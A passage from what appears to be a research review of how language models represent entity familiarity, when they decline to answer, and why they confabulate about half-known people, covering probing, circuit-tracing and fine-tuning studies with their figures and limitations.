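Other groups have since applied the method to small open models, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. In a joint post by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that these replications reproduced many of the original findings. One example is a two-step question that Gemma 2 2B answers by going from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. None of their examples covers the default to decline. They also compare attribution graphs to execution traces, because each graph shows how a model handled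 one prompt, not the general rule it follows. In many cases, error nodes made up so much of the graph that the researchers could not trace the important circuits.

The Batkin prompt has had one informal test in another model. The forum post that compared English and Arabic prompts in Gemma 2 2B identified 4,697 transcoder features that were active for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" but not for the Batkin prompt. Adding these features to the Batkin prompt at twice their usual activation raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top prediction. At five times their usual activation, the probability fell to 1.6% and the predictions became incoherent.

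This result is much weaker than it looks. The 4,697 features must include many that represent basketball or Jordan, so adding them supplies the answer as well as a signal that the name is familiar. In Haiku, the known-answer features made the model answer "chess". Removing all 4,697 features from the Jordan prompt did lower the probability of "basketball", but removing the same number of random features lowered it about as much. The experiment also could not test a default to decline, because it used a base model with no tendency to apologise.

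### A default or a detector

Ferrando's unknown-entity latent suggests a different mechanism, in which the model declines because it detects that an entity is unknown. If this detector misses an unfamiliar name, nothing prompts a refusal and the model answers. A model that declines by default refuses when a name activates nothing, and confabulates only if something wrongly activates the known-answer features. A default should therefore be safer with kinds of names the model has never encountered, but the model will also decline questions it could have answered whenever a known entity fails to register as familiar.

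Finding an unknown-entity latent doesn't show whether the model detects unfamiliar names or treats every name as unknown by default. Suppose that unknown-name features activate on every name, and that familiar entities then suppress them. A sparse autoencoder that reads the residual stream after this suppression would find a latent active only on unfamiliar names. It would look like a detector, although the model never detected anything about those names. Lindsey and colleagues consider their known-answer features similar to the latents Ferrando and colleagues found, and see their circuit as an explanation of how such features arise and take effect.

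The steering experiments suggest that the models differ. In Haiku, strengthening the known-answer features cut the probability of a refusal for Batkin from 99.7% to 9%, as expected if familiarity lifts a default. In Gemma 2 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found that strengthening the known-entity latent reduced refusals only slightly. Strengthening Gemma's unknown-entity direction made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player, but strengthening Haiku's unknown-name features could not make it decline the question about Jordan. In this respect, Gemma's direction behaves more like Haiku's can't-answer features, though the comparison rests on one example from each model.

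Gemma's response to new songs is also hard to reconcile with a simple default. If an unknown-entity signal were on for every name until familiarity suppressed it, nearly all the titles should have activated it, but at least 41% activated neither of Gemma's two main latents. The comparison with Haiku is loose, though, because song titles often contain no personal name, and Haiku's groups contain several features while Ferrando and colleagues steered with one latent at a time. Gemma may also have a default that its two main latents don't capture.

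The default to decline can't be universal, regardless of how Gemma behaves. It depends on fine-tuning, since the same Haiku weights produced "Pickleball" outside the conversation format. Li and Shi also found that some of the models they tested decline often and the rest never do.

### Whether the circuit amounts to self-knowledge

Ferrando and colleagues took their latents as evidence that models can have self-knowledge. Lindsey and colleagues make a similar claim in their introduction, which describes primitive "metacognitive" circuits that let Haiku tell the extent of its own knowledge. They are more cautious in their discussion, where they say it is unclear whether the mechanism reflects a deeper awareness beyond the ability to tell familiar entities from unfamiliar ones. The model may only be guessing what it is likely to know, based on the entity in the question.

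If the known-answer signal represents what the model knows, it should vary with the particular fact, and be strong for a question about Karpathy's field of research but weaker for one about a paper the model can't recall. If the signal is a guess based on the entity, it should be about the same for both questions.

The circuit that Lindsey and colleagues traced looks more like a guess about whether the model knows the answer. In the Jordan prompt, features for Jordan activate the known-answer features and also promote "basketball". They don't report any input from the retrieved sport to the known-answer features. If the two branches are separate, the known-answer features can activate even when the model hasn't retrieved an answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the circuits that determine whether the model "believes" it knows an answer may differ from those that compute the answer,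 and that this mismatch produces hallucinations like the one about Karpathy.

Still, a guess based on the entity can contain information about the model. Ferrando and colleagues sorted entities by what Gemma itself could recall, so a latent that predicts those labels for new entities predicts something about Gemma. The latent might predict them only because famous people are easier for every model to recall. To rule this out, researchers could check whether the latent predicts its own model's recall better than another model's recall of the same entities. If it did, it could reasonably be called self-knowledge in a limited sense, even if it often failed on particular facts.

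Lindsey and colleagues report that the known-answer features appear to be quite general, responding to more than the familiarity of named entities. They leave open how the model determines that it knows an answer in those other cases. They conjecture that more advanced models will have more sophisticated circuits of this kind.

The same study found that Haiku misdescribes how it does addition. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the rough size of the sum on one pathway and works out the last digit on another. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. This explanation evidently came from what people write about addition, not from access to its own computation. A model could misdescribe how it reaches an answer and still correctly register whether it has one, which is what the known-answer features concern.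 But the example shows that a model's plausible statements about itself, including "I don't have reliable information", need not come from inspecting what it knows.

Fine-tuning can also test for self-knowledge. If a model internally represents whether it has the right answer, training it to decline when it doesn't should be fairly easy, because the training only has to connect refusals to that representation. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind. The paper distinguishes associated hallucinations, which depend on something the model has learned about the entity, from unassociated ones, which don't. The ImageNet answer looks like an associated hallucination, since Karpathy's link to deep learning makes it plausible.

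The researchers trained one version of a model to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations, and another to decline 1,000 that had produced associated ones. They also trained both versions on 1,000 questions that the model had answered correctly, with the answers unchanged. The first version's refusals carried over to new questions of the same type, but it declined only 28% of the questions that led to associated hallucinations. The second version declined only 33% of those, even though it had been trained on that type of error.

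So the models could learn to decline when they had little information to draw on, but not reliably when their associations with a familiar entity led to a false answer. The researchers attribute this to the internal states behind these associated hallucinations, which vary too much between entities for the model to learn a common pattern. A larger training set might have worked better, and poor generalisation after 1,000 examples doesn't prove that no usable signal exists. But if Haiku's known-answer features tracked whether each particular fact was available, and other models had similar features, this kind of training should have been easier.

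## Degrees of familiarity and the half-known entity

A common explanation of confabulation predicts that models will have trouble declining when an entity is familiar, because it locates the problem in half-known entities. It has four premises:

1. Familiarity comes in degrees.
2. Familiarity grows with less exposure than facts need, so a name can register as familiar before the model has learned much about the entity.
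3. Enough familiarity switches off declining.
4. Retrieval then fails, and a plausible attribute fills the gap.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's false answer about Andrej Karpathy is the best-known illustration. The steering and circuit-tracing experiments mostly provide evidence about whether familiarity stops a model from declining to answer. The first two premises are about what a model retains from training, so they need different evidence.

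### A threshold model

A small model with invented numbers shows how the premises fit together. Suppose a basketball player's name appears in *n* training documents. Let the name's familiarity be

F(n) = n / (n + 20)

and let the chance of retrieving any particular fact about the player be

R(n) = n / (n + 500)

Familiarity and retrieval both rise from 0 towards 1, but familiarity reaches 0.5 after 20 documents and retrieval only after 500. The model answers when familiarity is above 0.5 and declines otherwise. If it answers without retrieving the fact, the answer is wrong.

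| Player (invented) | Documents | Familiarity | Chance of retrieving the fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 2 | 0.09 | 0.4% | Declines |
| Second-division professional | 100 | 0.83 | 17% | Answers, wrong 83% of the time |
| Star | 10,000 | 0.998 | 95% | Answers, wrong 5% of the time |

The error rate is highest just above the threshold. With 21 documents, the model answers and is wrong 96% of the time. So if the explanation is right, a model that can decline to answer should confabulate most about moderately obscure entities and less about the most obscure ones.

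Most of the professional's error rate comes from retrieval growing more slowly than familiarity. If both grew equally fast, the rate would fall from 83% to 17%.

A stricter threshold would also help. At 0.96, the model would decline questions about anyone with fewer than 480 documents. But familiarity has almost levelled off at that point, and a player with 480 documents scores only 0.038 below the star. A little noise in the signal would make the model decline questions about famous people too.

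The explanation depends less on familiarity having degrees than it seems to. If familiarity were a switch that came on after 20 documents, the model would still hallucinate about the professional. Degrees make it possible to fix the problem by moving the threshold.

### Labels that leave out the middle

Ferrando and colleagues discarded entities for which the model got exactly one attribute right, a group that would include many half-known entities. If a model has an independent one-in-six chance of retrieving each of three attributes of the second-division basketball professional, he has a 35% chance of being discarded and a 58% chance of being counted as unknown because the model got none right.

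The 58% matters as much as the discarded cases. If a latent is active on this player because his name is familiar, the scoring rule lowers its separation score. The rule therefore favours latents that stay off when the model recognises a name but recalls no facts about the person. The known-entity latent may track recall more closely than familiarity, which would make it poorly suited to finding half-known entities.

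### Famous, obscure and invented names

A real but obscure person seems an obvious candidate for a half-known entity. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, preprint, July 2026) compared famous, obscure and invented entities in four versions of Bielik, a model family built for Polish. For each of four domains (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), it used 42 famous entities, such as the footballer Robert Lewandowski, 42 obscure real ones, such as lower-league athletes and small villages, and 42 invented ones with plausible Polish names. The prompt asked for one sentence saying who or what the entity was.

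Brzezinka took all the main readings at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. One came from an ordinary probe. The other needs no training, and measures how widely a layer's activity spreads over its MLP neurons. If a_i is the activation of neuron *i*, its share of the activity is

p_i = a_i² / Σ_j a_j²

The sum Σ_i p_i² then measures concentration. It equals 1 if a single neuron is active and 0.01 if 100 neurons are equally active. Brzezinka also used the entropy of the shares, −Σ_i p_i log p_i, which rises as activity spreads out. Both measures were based on a guess that activity is more concentrated when the model retrieves something about an entity than when it has nothing to retrieve.

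For athletes, the better of the two measures at its best layer gave these AUROCs:

| Bielik model | Famous against obscure | Obscure against invented |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 7 billion | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 0.81 |

Choosing the best layer inflates such scores. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels for famous and invented athletes and repeated the search, about one shuffle in twenty scored above 0.70 to 0.72. The smallest model's 0.70 could therefore be due to chance. Probes separated obscure from invented athletes somewhat better, at 0.82 to 0.91. Across all four domains, they separated famous from obscure real names at 0.96 to 1.00.

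Bielik's activations almost always distinguish an obscure athlete from a famous one, but often fail to distinguish an obscure athlete from one who does not exist. Most of these obscure people aren't half-known in the sense the explanation needs. The model barely recognizes their names, and a model that declined whenever familiarity was low would also decline questions about them. The half-known cases are more likely to be among the people Brzezinka classed as famous.

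The smallest Bielik model separated famous from obscure athletes with an AUROC of 0.99, yet it did not answer fully correctly about any of the 42 famous ones. This is the closest that either of Brzezinka's preprints comes to showing that a model can register a name as familiar while knowing few facts about the person. The evidence is indirect because it compares models of different sizes rather than names with different amounts of exposure. An AUROC near 1 also shows only that the famous names rank above the obscure ones, not how far above.

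Brzezinka put the same questions to two Gemma-4 models, which have no special focus on Polish. Famous and invented names separated well for cities and writers (0.92 to 1.00) but less well for athletes and musicians (0.66 to 0.87), many of whom are famous mainly in Poland. This is consistent with a signal that depends on each model's training data rather than on the researcher's labels.

The other check was to train a probe on one domain and test it on another. This worked almost perfectly among athletes, writers and musicians in every Bielik model, but a probe trained on cities and tested on athletes scored as low as 0.64. Much of the apparent difference between people and places came from the wording of the prompts, which began with "what is" for cities and "who is" for people. When Brzezinka used a neutral question for both writers and cities, probes trained on writers scored at least 0.999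 on cities, though probes trained on cities still scored only 0.82 to 0.98 on writers.

### Familiarity and popularity

Comparing famous people with obscure ones can't show whether familiarity rises gradually between them. Brzezinka's second preprint, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, therefore uses a dataset whose 1,200 real entities are spread evenly over ten levels of popularity, measured by twelve months of page views on Polish Wikipedia.

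For each of the twelve models, Brzezinka trained a probe to separate entities in the top three popularity levels from the invented names, then used the Spearman correlation to compare the probe's scores with the popularity of all the real entities. This correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Model family | Background | Correlation of familiarity with popularity |
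|---|---|---|
| Bielik (4 models) | Built for Polish | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| PLLuM (3 models) | Existing models trained further on Polish text | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Gemma-4 (2 models) | Multilingual | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 (3 models) | Multilingual | About 0 to 0.11 |

In the largest Bielik model, familiarity rises with an entity's popularity across the whole range. The largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models separate real names from invented ones, but their scores barely change between the least and most popular real entities. This suggests that familiarity is graded in some models and closer to all-or-nothing in others, at least for Polish names.

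Model size does not explain the difference, since Qwen3's correlation with popularity stays near zero from 1.7 billion to 14 billion weights. Training on Polish text seems to matter, because two PLLuM models show stronger correlations than the models they were built from. The correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 for the one based on Mistral NeMo and from 0.19 to 0.36 for the one based on Llama 3.1 8B.

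The training design biases the probes towards popularity, since their examples of real entities were all popular. This bias can't fully explain the gradient, because the same procedure produced almost no gradient in Qwen3. A bigger problem is that page views are a poor measure of how often a model saw an entity in training. The page views come from a recent year, while the models trained on older text, and a page can have many readers even if few documents mention the person. The comparison also covers only four families, and models in the same family share much of their training.

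Familiarity may still be graded in Gemma-4 and Qwen3 where their training data has enough text, with most of these Polish names near the bottom of the scale. If so, the least popular names should look much like invented ones, but they don't. An English dataset with the same design would help settle this.

Whether an entity is half-known depends on the model as well as the entity. A moderately famous Polish novelist may be partly familiar to Bielik, while in Gemma-4 the same name may register about as strongly as any other real Polish name. It also depends on the question, since a model may be able to give the novelist's nationality but not the title of their first book.

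### Spelling and common names

The flat scores in Gemma-4 and Qwen3 raise the possibility that a probe separates real names from invented ones only because invented names look slightly odd, regardless of whether the model encountered the person in training.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* tested how well classifiers given only the letters of a name could separate real names from invented ones. The best classifier, which used short character sequences, reached an AUROC of 0.786, while name length and token count reached at most 0.61. The probes scored higher in the largest model of each family, with 0.859 in Qwen3, 0.871 in Gemma-4, 0.903 in PLLuM and 0.934 in Bielik.

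Spelling alone therefore scores more than halfway between chance and perfect, and the probes improve on it by 0.07 to 0.15. The spelling score of 0.786 comes from one simple classifier, though Brzezinka treats it as a ceiling on what the form of a name can reveal. A language model has read far more names and could judge their plausibility better. In Qwen3, where the probe improves least on spelling and familiarity hardly varies with popularity, much of the signal could come from the form of the name.

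The objection is weaker for Bielik. Comparisons between famous and obscure people involve only real names, so odd invented spellings can't explain the separation of 0.96 to 1.00, or why familiarity rises with popularity among real entities. The correlation also rose in both PLLuM models after they trained on more Polish text, which doesn't change how names are spelled.

A frequent first name followed by a frequent surname might register as familiar even if the combination never appeared in the model's training data. Brzezinka did not control for how often the parts of each name occur. A fairer test would compare real people with invented ones whose names recombine the same first names and surnames. In Wang and Song's questionnaire, models were no more likely to claim to know a person who shared a celebrity's surname, but their activations might still respond to the surname.

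### Counting names and facts in training data

A model may need less exposure to an entity to recognize it than to learn facts about it. Testing this requires counting how often the entity appears in the training data. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith et al., 2025) used such counts to study factual knowledge. The researchers worked with OLMo, an open model family whose developers publish the training data in order, and searched about two trillion tokens for some 10,000 names and terms. They also studied GPT-J, but had counts for that model only over the full dataset.

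For each kind of fact, such as the instrument a musician plays, they asked whether one linear map could stand in for the model's retrieval:

o ≈ W s + b

Here *s* is the entity's vector at a middle layer, and *o* is the final vector from which the model produces its answer. They estimated *W* and *b* from eight examples, then used the linear map to edit an entity's vector and checked whether the model gave another entity's answer, for instance that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. The share of successful edits measures how well the map captures retrieval.

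In OLMo, this share correlated at 0.82 with how often the entity and the answer appeared together in training, and at 0.66 with how often the entity appeared at all. Edits worked more than 90% of the time for relations whose pairs appeared together in training, on average, at least 1,000 times for the seven-billion-weight OLMo, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo. In OLMo, it didn't matter how far training had got when the pairs reached that number.

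A model can learn a fact from fewer exposures than these thresholds. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included five examples. The edits worked only 44% of the time. A model can evidently retrieve rare facts that don't fit a single linear map.

The counts still suggest why a model might recognize a name before it can recall facts about the person. Almost every passage that gives a person's birthplace also contains the person's name, but most passages that mention the person leave out the birthplace, so the name appears in training more often than any one fact about the person. The engineers on the GPT-5 system card are an extreme case. This difference shows that familiarity needs less exposure only if a name becomes familiar about as easily, per mention, as a fact becomes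 retrievable. Merullo and colleagues did not measure name familiarity, so this remains an assumption.

Their work does show that a model's internal organisation reflects how often a term appeared in its training data. They trained a regression to estimate how often answers appeared in that data. With measures of how well the linear map worked, its estimates were within a factor of ten of the truth about 70% of the time. It did barely better than guessing the average when given only the model's output probabilities and accuracy. Individual estimates could still be far off: Princess Diana appeared 27,094 times, but the regression estimated 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's.

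### How facts and false answers emerge together

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked fact learning from the start of training in a model with 44 million weights, small enough to retrain many times. They trained it on biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. They then tested it on new sentences about the same people, so it could not succeed by memorising the wording.

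The model learned in three stages. It first picked up the overall frequency of each attribute, such as how common each birthplace was. Its performance then stayed flat for a period roughly proportional to the number of people in the dataset, while it developed the attention patterns that carry information from the name to the answer. It learned facts about individuals only after this plateau. When the researchers gave a new model these attention patterns from the start, the plateau disappeared.

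The model was also tested on names that were not in its training data. For these names, the best prediction of a birthplace is the overall frequency of birthplaces. With ten equally common cities, this gives an average loss (the penalty for putting low probability on the right answer) of ln 10, or 2.3. A model that gives one arbitrary city a 90% probability has an average loss of about 4.1, because that city is usually wrong.

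As soon as the model began to learn about individuals, it also began making confident false predictions about people who were not in its training data. It was less confident about them than about people it had trained on, so its output gave some indication of whether a name was in the training data. Unfamiliar names may partly match stored ones, leading the model to retrieve fragments of other people's biographies, though Zucchet and colleagues did not test this.

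These entities are unknown rather than half-known, and the model had no way to decline to answer. The experiment therefore supports only the last premise, that the model supplies a plausible attribute when it retrieves nothing. It also shows that this can happen without familiarity.

Names that appear often in the training data shorten the plateau, and rare names determine how long the model takes to learn about everybody. Real text mentions a few people constantly and most people hardly ever. A model trained on it could therefore leave the plateau early because of celebrities and start making confident predictions about everyone, long before it has learned much about people who are mentioned only moderately often.

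Later training can also damage facts the model already holds. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on new people, its recall of the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies only partly prevented this. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a toy network with no attention behaved similarly, so the damage was probably in the MLPs. Such damage could turn a known entity into a half-known one if the name still registered as familiar after the facts were lost. The study did not measure familiarity, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

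### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Developers fine-tune chat models on example answers, some of which contain facts the models did not learn earlier. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how training on new facts affects the facts a model already knows. They first graded how well a version of PaLM 2, an older Google model, knew each fact. To do this, they asked about each fact with ten different sets of examples in the prompt and took both the model's most likely answer and multiple random samples.

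| Grade | The model's most likely answer | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right, though some random samples are | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right, and no sample is either | 36% |

Retrieval evidently comes in degrees too, with 40% of the facts between the extremes.

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions and answers with different proportions of unknown facts. It learned the unknown ones much more slowly than the others. Once it had learned them, it answered fewer of the test questions correctly. A linear formula described the relationship well:

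accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of examples that are known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that are unknown and learned)

With only known facts, all of them learned, the predicted accuracy is 44.2%. With only unknown facts, it is 28.6%.

Stopping training early avoided most of the harm. A model fine-tuned only on unknown facts still got 95.6% of the highly known test questions right if training stopped when performance on held-out questions peaked, but only 55.8% if training continued until it had memorised every example. The most useful examples were those the model only sometimes got right. Fine-tuning on these "maybe known" facts gave an overall accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for highly known facts.

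Long training with such examples must have damaged facts the model could previously recall, or the way it retrieves them, much as Zucchet and colleagues saw in their small model. The usual account of this harm, that the examples teach the model to state things it has no basis for, can't explain all of it. The researchers scored only whether answers were right, so a greater readiness to guess would not by itself make the model fail on facts it had recalled every time.

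*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) proposes that when a model can't learn the right answer to an unfamiliar example, it learns what answers to such examples generally look like. On this account, the model then gives that kind of answer to any unfamiliar question.

They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C, while those to familiar questions were split evenly among all four letters. On new questions, the model favoured the right letter when the question was familiar. As questions became less familiar, its predictions moved towards an even split between B and C.

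The researchers trained a model on trivia questions, replacing the answers to unfamiliar ones with "I don't know". The model then gave this response more often as new questions became less familiar. When the researchers instead gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to randomly chosen questions, the model's responses no longer depended on familiarity.

The same held for reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for its answers. One scheme gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or declining. If the chance of being right is *p*, the average reward for answering is

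2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

The expected reward for answering, 5*p* − 3, is never below −3, so guessing was never worse than declining, and the model guessed. Another scheme gave 0 for declining. Answering then has the higher expected reward only if *p* is above 0.6, and the model declined more often as questions became less familiar. Developers' choice of rewards can therefore set the threshold that was assumed in the simple model above.

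How a model handles a half-known entity depends on whether it treats the name or the requested fact as unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues graded each question by how badly the original model answered it, so their tests did not separate hard questions about obscure people from those asking for obscure facts about famous people. If fine-tuning links declining mainly to unfamiliar names, the model could learn to say "I don't know" about obscure people and still invent details about people whose names appeared often in its training data.

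## Familiarity does not show that an answer is true

A familiar person's name registers as familiar whether the model's answer about them is right or wrong, so a detector needs a signal about the answer itself to catch a false one. Several research groups have found signals in models' activations that predict errors. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (October 2025, revised 2026), Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue that these signals mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned. Recall can also produce false answers, so even a strong sign of recall doesn't show that an answer is true.

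Given the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model may wrongly answer "Chicago" because Obama and Chicago appear together so often in its training text. It would retrieve Chicago through the same enrichment and extraction steps as a true answer. With an obscure name such as "Brenda Johnston", the model has little to retrieve and may guess a plausible city such as Portland. If the activations only reflect how much the model draws on the name, a detector could distinguish the Portland answer, but not the Chicago answer, from a true one.

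Cheang and colleagues pair this error with an answer from the same association that they present as true, that Obama studied in Chicago. That answer is also the kind of error they describe, because Obama taught law in Chicago but studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

### Sorting errors by their dependence on the name

The experiments used 12,293 prompts, each about the father, mother, spouse or date of birth of a person in Wikidata. The researchers chose these attributes because each has a single right answer that is hard to guess. For each prompt, the researchers took the most likely continuation from the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

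For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the name and measured how far this changed the model's predictions for the next token. Let P be the normal distribution over next tokens, Q the distribution with attention blocked, and M the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JS = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

It is 0 if the block changes nothing, and reaches its maximum of log 2 (about 0.69) if P and Q have no tokens in common.

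Suppose, with invented numbers, blocking lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 80% to 10%. If we treat all other answers as one, the divergence is 0.28. If blocking lowers the probability of "Portland" only from 10% to 7%, the divergence is about 0.001.

The cut-off was the average divergence for correct answers. Errors above it counted as associated hallucinations, and the rest as unassociated ones.

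| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

By this measure, 16% of Llama's errors were associated, but the share depends on the cut-off. The cut-off is the average for correct answers, and many correct answers must fall below it. An error could therefore depend on the name as much as an ordinary correct answer does and still count as unassociated.

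An answer can also depend on a person's name without depending on anything the model has learned about that person. Some attention heads link "Sven" to Swedish regardless of who has the name, so blocking attention could change the name a model gives for an invented Sven's father, even though the model has learned nothing about this Sven.

The popularity results suggest that such cases are uncommon. The researchers divided the people into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. Llama's results for the two outer groups were:

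| Page views | Correct | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors occur mainly with popular people and are rare for obscure ones. If clues in the name produced most of these errors, they should also be common for obscure people. The popular people in these cases are good candidates for half-known entities, because the model has some information about them but does not produce the right fact.

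Cheang and colleagues warn that associated errors may make up many of the errors users encounter, because people tend to ask about popular subjects. Even in the most popular group, however, unassociated errors were more than twice as common as associated ones. Popularity is still a useful guide to the overall error rate, which fell from 95% in the least popular group to 48% in the most popular, but it can't separate correct answers from associated errors. Excluding unassociated errors, about one answer in six was wrong in the least popular group and one in five in the most popular.

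### What detectors catch

The researchers tested five ways of detecting errors. For each type of error, they trained on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors and tested on 200 of each, repeating this with five random splits. The AUROCs for Llama were:

| What the detector reads | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the name's last token | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the end of the prompt to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
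| Final-layer vector at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Every method detected unassociated errors well. On associated errors, the probes on internal states did somewhat better than guessing, while token probability and page views did no better than guessing. In Mistral, the final-layer vector again did best on associated errors, but reached only 0.63.

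At a cut-off of 0.5, detection caught 60% of associated errors but also wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. It caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged 7.5% of correct answers.

An average over all errors can hide this weakness. If *w* is the share of errors that are associated, a fixed score has an overall AUROC of

AUROC_all = w × AUROC_associated + (1 − w) × AUROC_unassociated

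With the token-probability figures above and *w* = 0.16, the result is 0.16 × 0.49 + 0.84 × 0.86, or 0.80. A method could score this well on a benchmark even though it does no better than chance on about one error in six.

The refusal-training experiment described earlier produced the same pattern. After training on unassociated errors, Llama declined 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors. After training on associated errors, it declined only 33% of new questions that led to associated errors and 23.5% of those that led to unassociated errors. The version trained on unassociated errors also declined questions Llama had previously answered correctly about as often (29.5%) as questions that led to associated errors (28%).

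### How much of the result comes from the labels

Part of this contrast follows from how the researchers labelled the errors. They sorted them by what happens when the model can't attend to the name, so a detector that uses attention to the name was bound to find a difference between the types.

The labelling also makes some results for token probability more likely. When a model spreads its probability over many answers, blocking the name often leaves a similar spread, so the divergence is small and uncertain errors tend to count as unassociated. To count as associated, an error had to depend on the name more than the average correct answer does, which selects errors that resemble confident correct answers. It is therefore not surprising that token probability didn't separate associated errors from correct answers.

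Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels make the attention result expected, and they offer other evidence. They corrupted the vectors at the name's tokens and, in a separate test, the vector at the end of the prompt. Both changes affected associated errors about as much as correct answers, and unassociated errors much less. However, corrupting the name's vectors is not very independent of the attention test, because it damages the same information that the attention block prevents the model from reading.

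The length of the name's vector is better evidence, because the model computes this vector before attention carries information from it to the end of the prompt. In layers 10 to 15 of Llama, these vectors were about as long for associated errors as for correct answers, but about 5% shorter for unassociated errors. The popularity pattern also supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, because page views don't depend on the model.

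Activations at the end of the prompt suggest why the model could learn to decline more easily when it would otherwise make an unassociated error than an associated one. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, began at about 0.9 within all three groups. By layer 25, it had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to 0.5 for unassociated errors. When little information arrives from the name, the vectors keep more of what they share from the prompt's wording, and training can connect that common pattern to declining.

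This evidence supports the claim that the activations *mainly* reflect recall, but it doesn't rule out that they also carry some information about truth. The best probe scored 0.69 on associated errors (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), even though the labeling method selected errors that would be hard to distinguish from correct answers. A fairer test would match correct and incorrect answers for popularity and confidence, without using attention to choose them.

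### Familiar athletes with invented achievements

Familiarity and correctness also differ in the Bielik models, in a study whose labels don't involve attention. Brzezinka had each model write five one-sentence answers about each of 42 famous athletes, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the answers were factually correct. A model counted as fully correct on an athlete only if all five answers were judged correct.

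| Bielik model | Familiarity probe, famous against invented (AUROC) | Fully correct, strict judge | Fully correct, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The lenient version required the right identity and sport and no significant invented achievements, but allowed omissions and cut-off sentences.

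The smaller models often identified an athlete correctly and then added something false, such as a world championship that Robert Lewandowski never won. They had clearly recalled something about the person, but neither familiarity with the name nor the true part of the answer makes the rest reliable.

Familiarity may keep growing beyond 1.5 billion weights even though the scores stay flat. Telling a famous athlete from an invented one is easy, so the scores are already close to 1 and have little room to rise. The result is still informative, because accuracy varied widely while recognition on this test stayed near perfect.

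The strict results make the models look less reliable than they were. Answers were limited to 64 tokens, and the strict grading made no allowance for sentences cut off by that limit. An answer also counted as incorrect if the software couldn't read the judge's verdict. Requiring all five answers to be right lowers the score further. If each answer independently had an 85% chance of being right, all five would be right only 44% of the time, close to the largest model's 19 out of 42.

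The judge also accepted wrong answers, including one that credited the sprinter Ewa Swoboda with a European indoor title in 2018, when no European indoor championship was held. Brzezinka used judges from only one model family in this study, though the improvement with size appears under both sets of rules.

Brzezinka also tested whether a probe on each model's activations could separate the famous athletes the model described correctly from those it got wrong. Testing four models at three correctness thresholds gave twelve comparisons, eight of which had at least eight athletes in each group. In those eight, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93. The highest score came from the largest model, but its incorrect group had only nine athletes. Each score also came from the best layer found for that comparison. These results leave open whether activations reliably indicate correctness for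 familiar athletes.

### A score for each entity

Familiarity can predict errors when a dataset includes both well-known and obscure entities. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, the largest Bielik model answered correctly 6% of the time for the least popular tenth of real entities and 68% of the time for the most popular tenth. Popularity could explain both familiarity and correctness, so Brzezinka tested whether the familiarity score still helped to predict errors after accounting for page views and entity type. It did in the largest Bielik model (p = 0.013) and in Qwen3 14B (p < 0.001).

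Another comparison in the same preprint is hard to interpret. On a measure of error where lower is better, the reported scores are 0.662 for familiarity and 0.606 for page views, yet Brzezinka concludes that familiarity was better for choosing which questions Bielik should answer.

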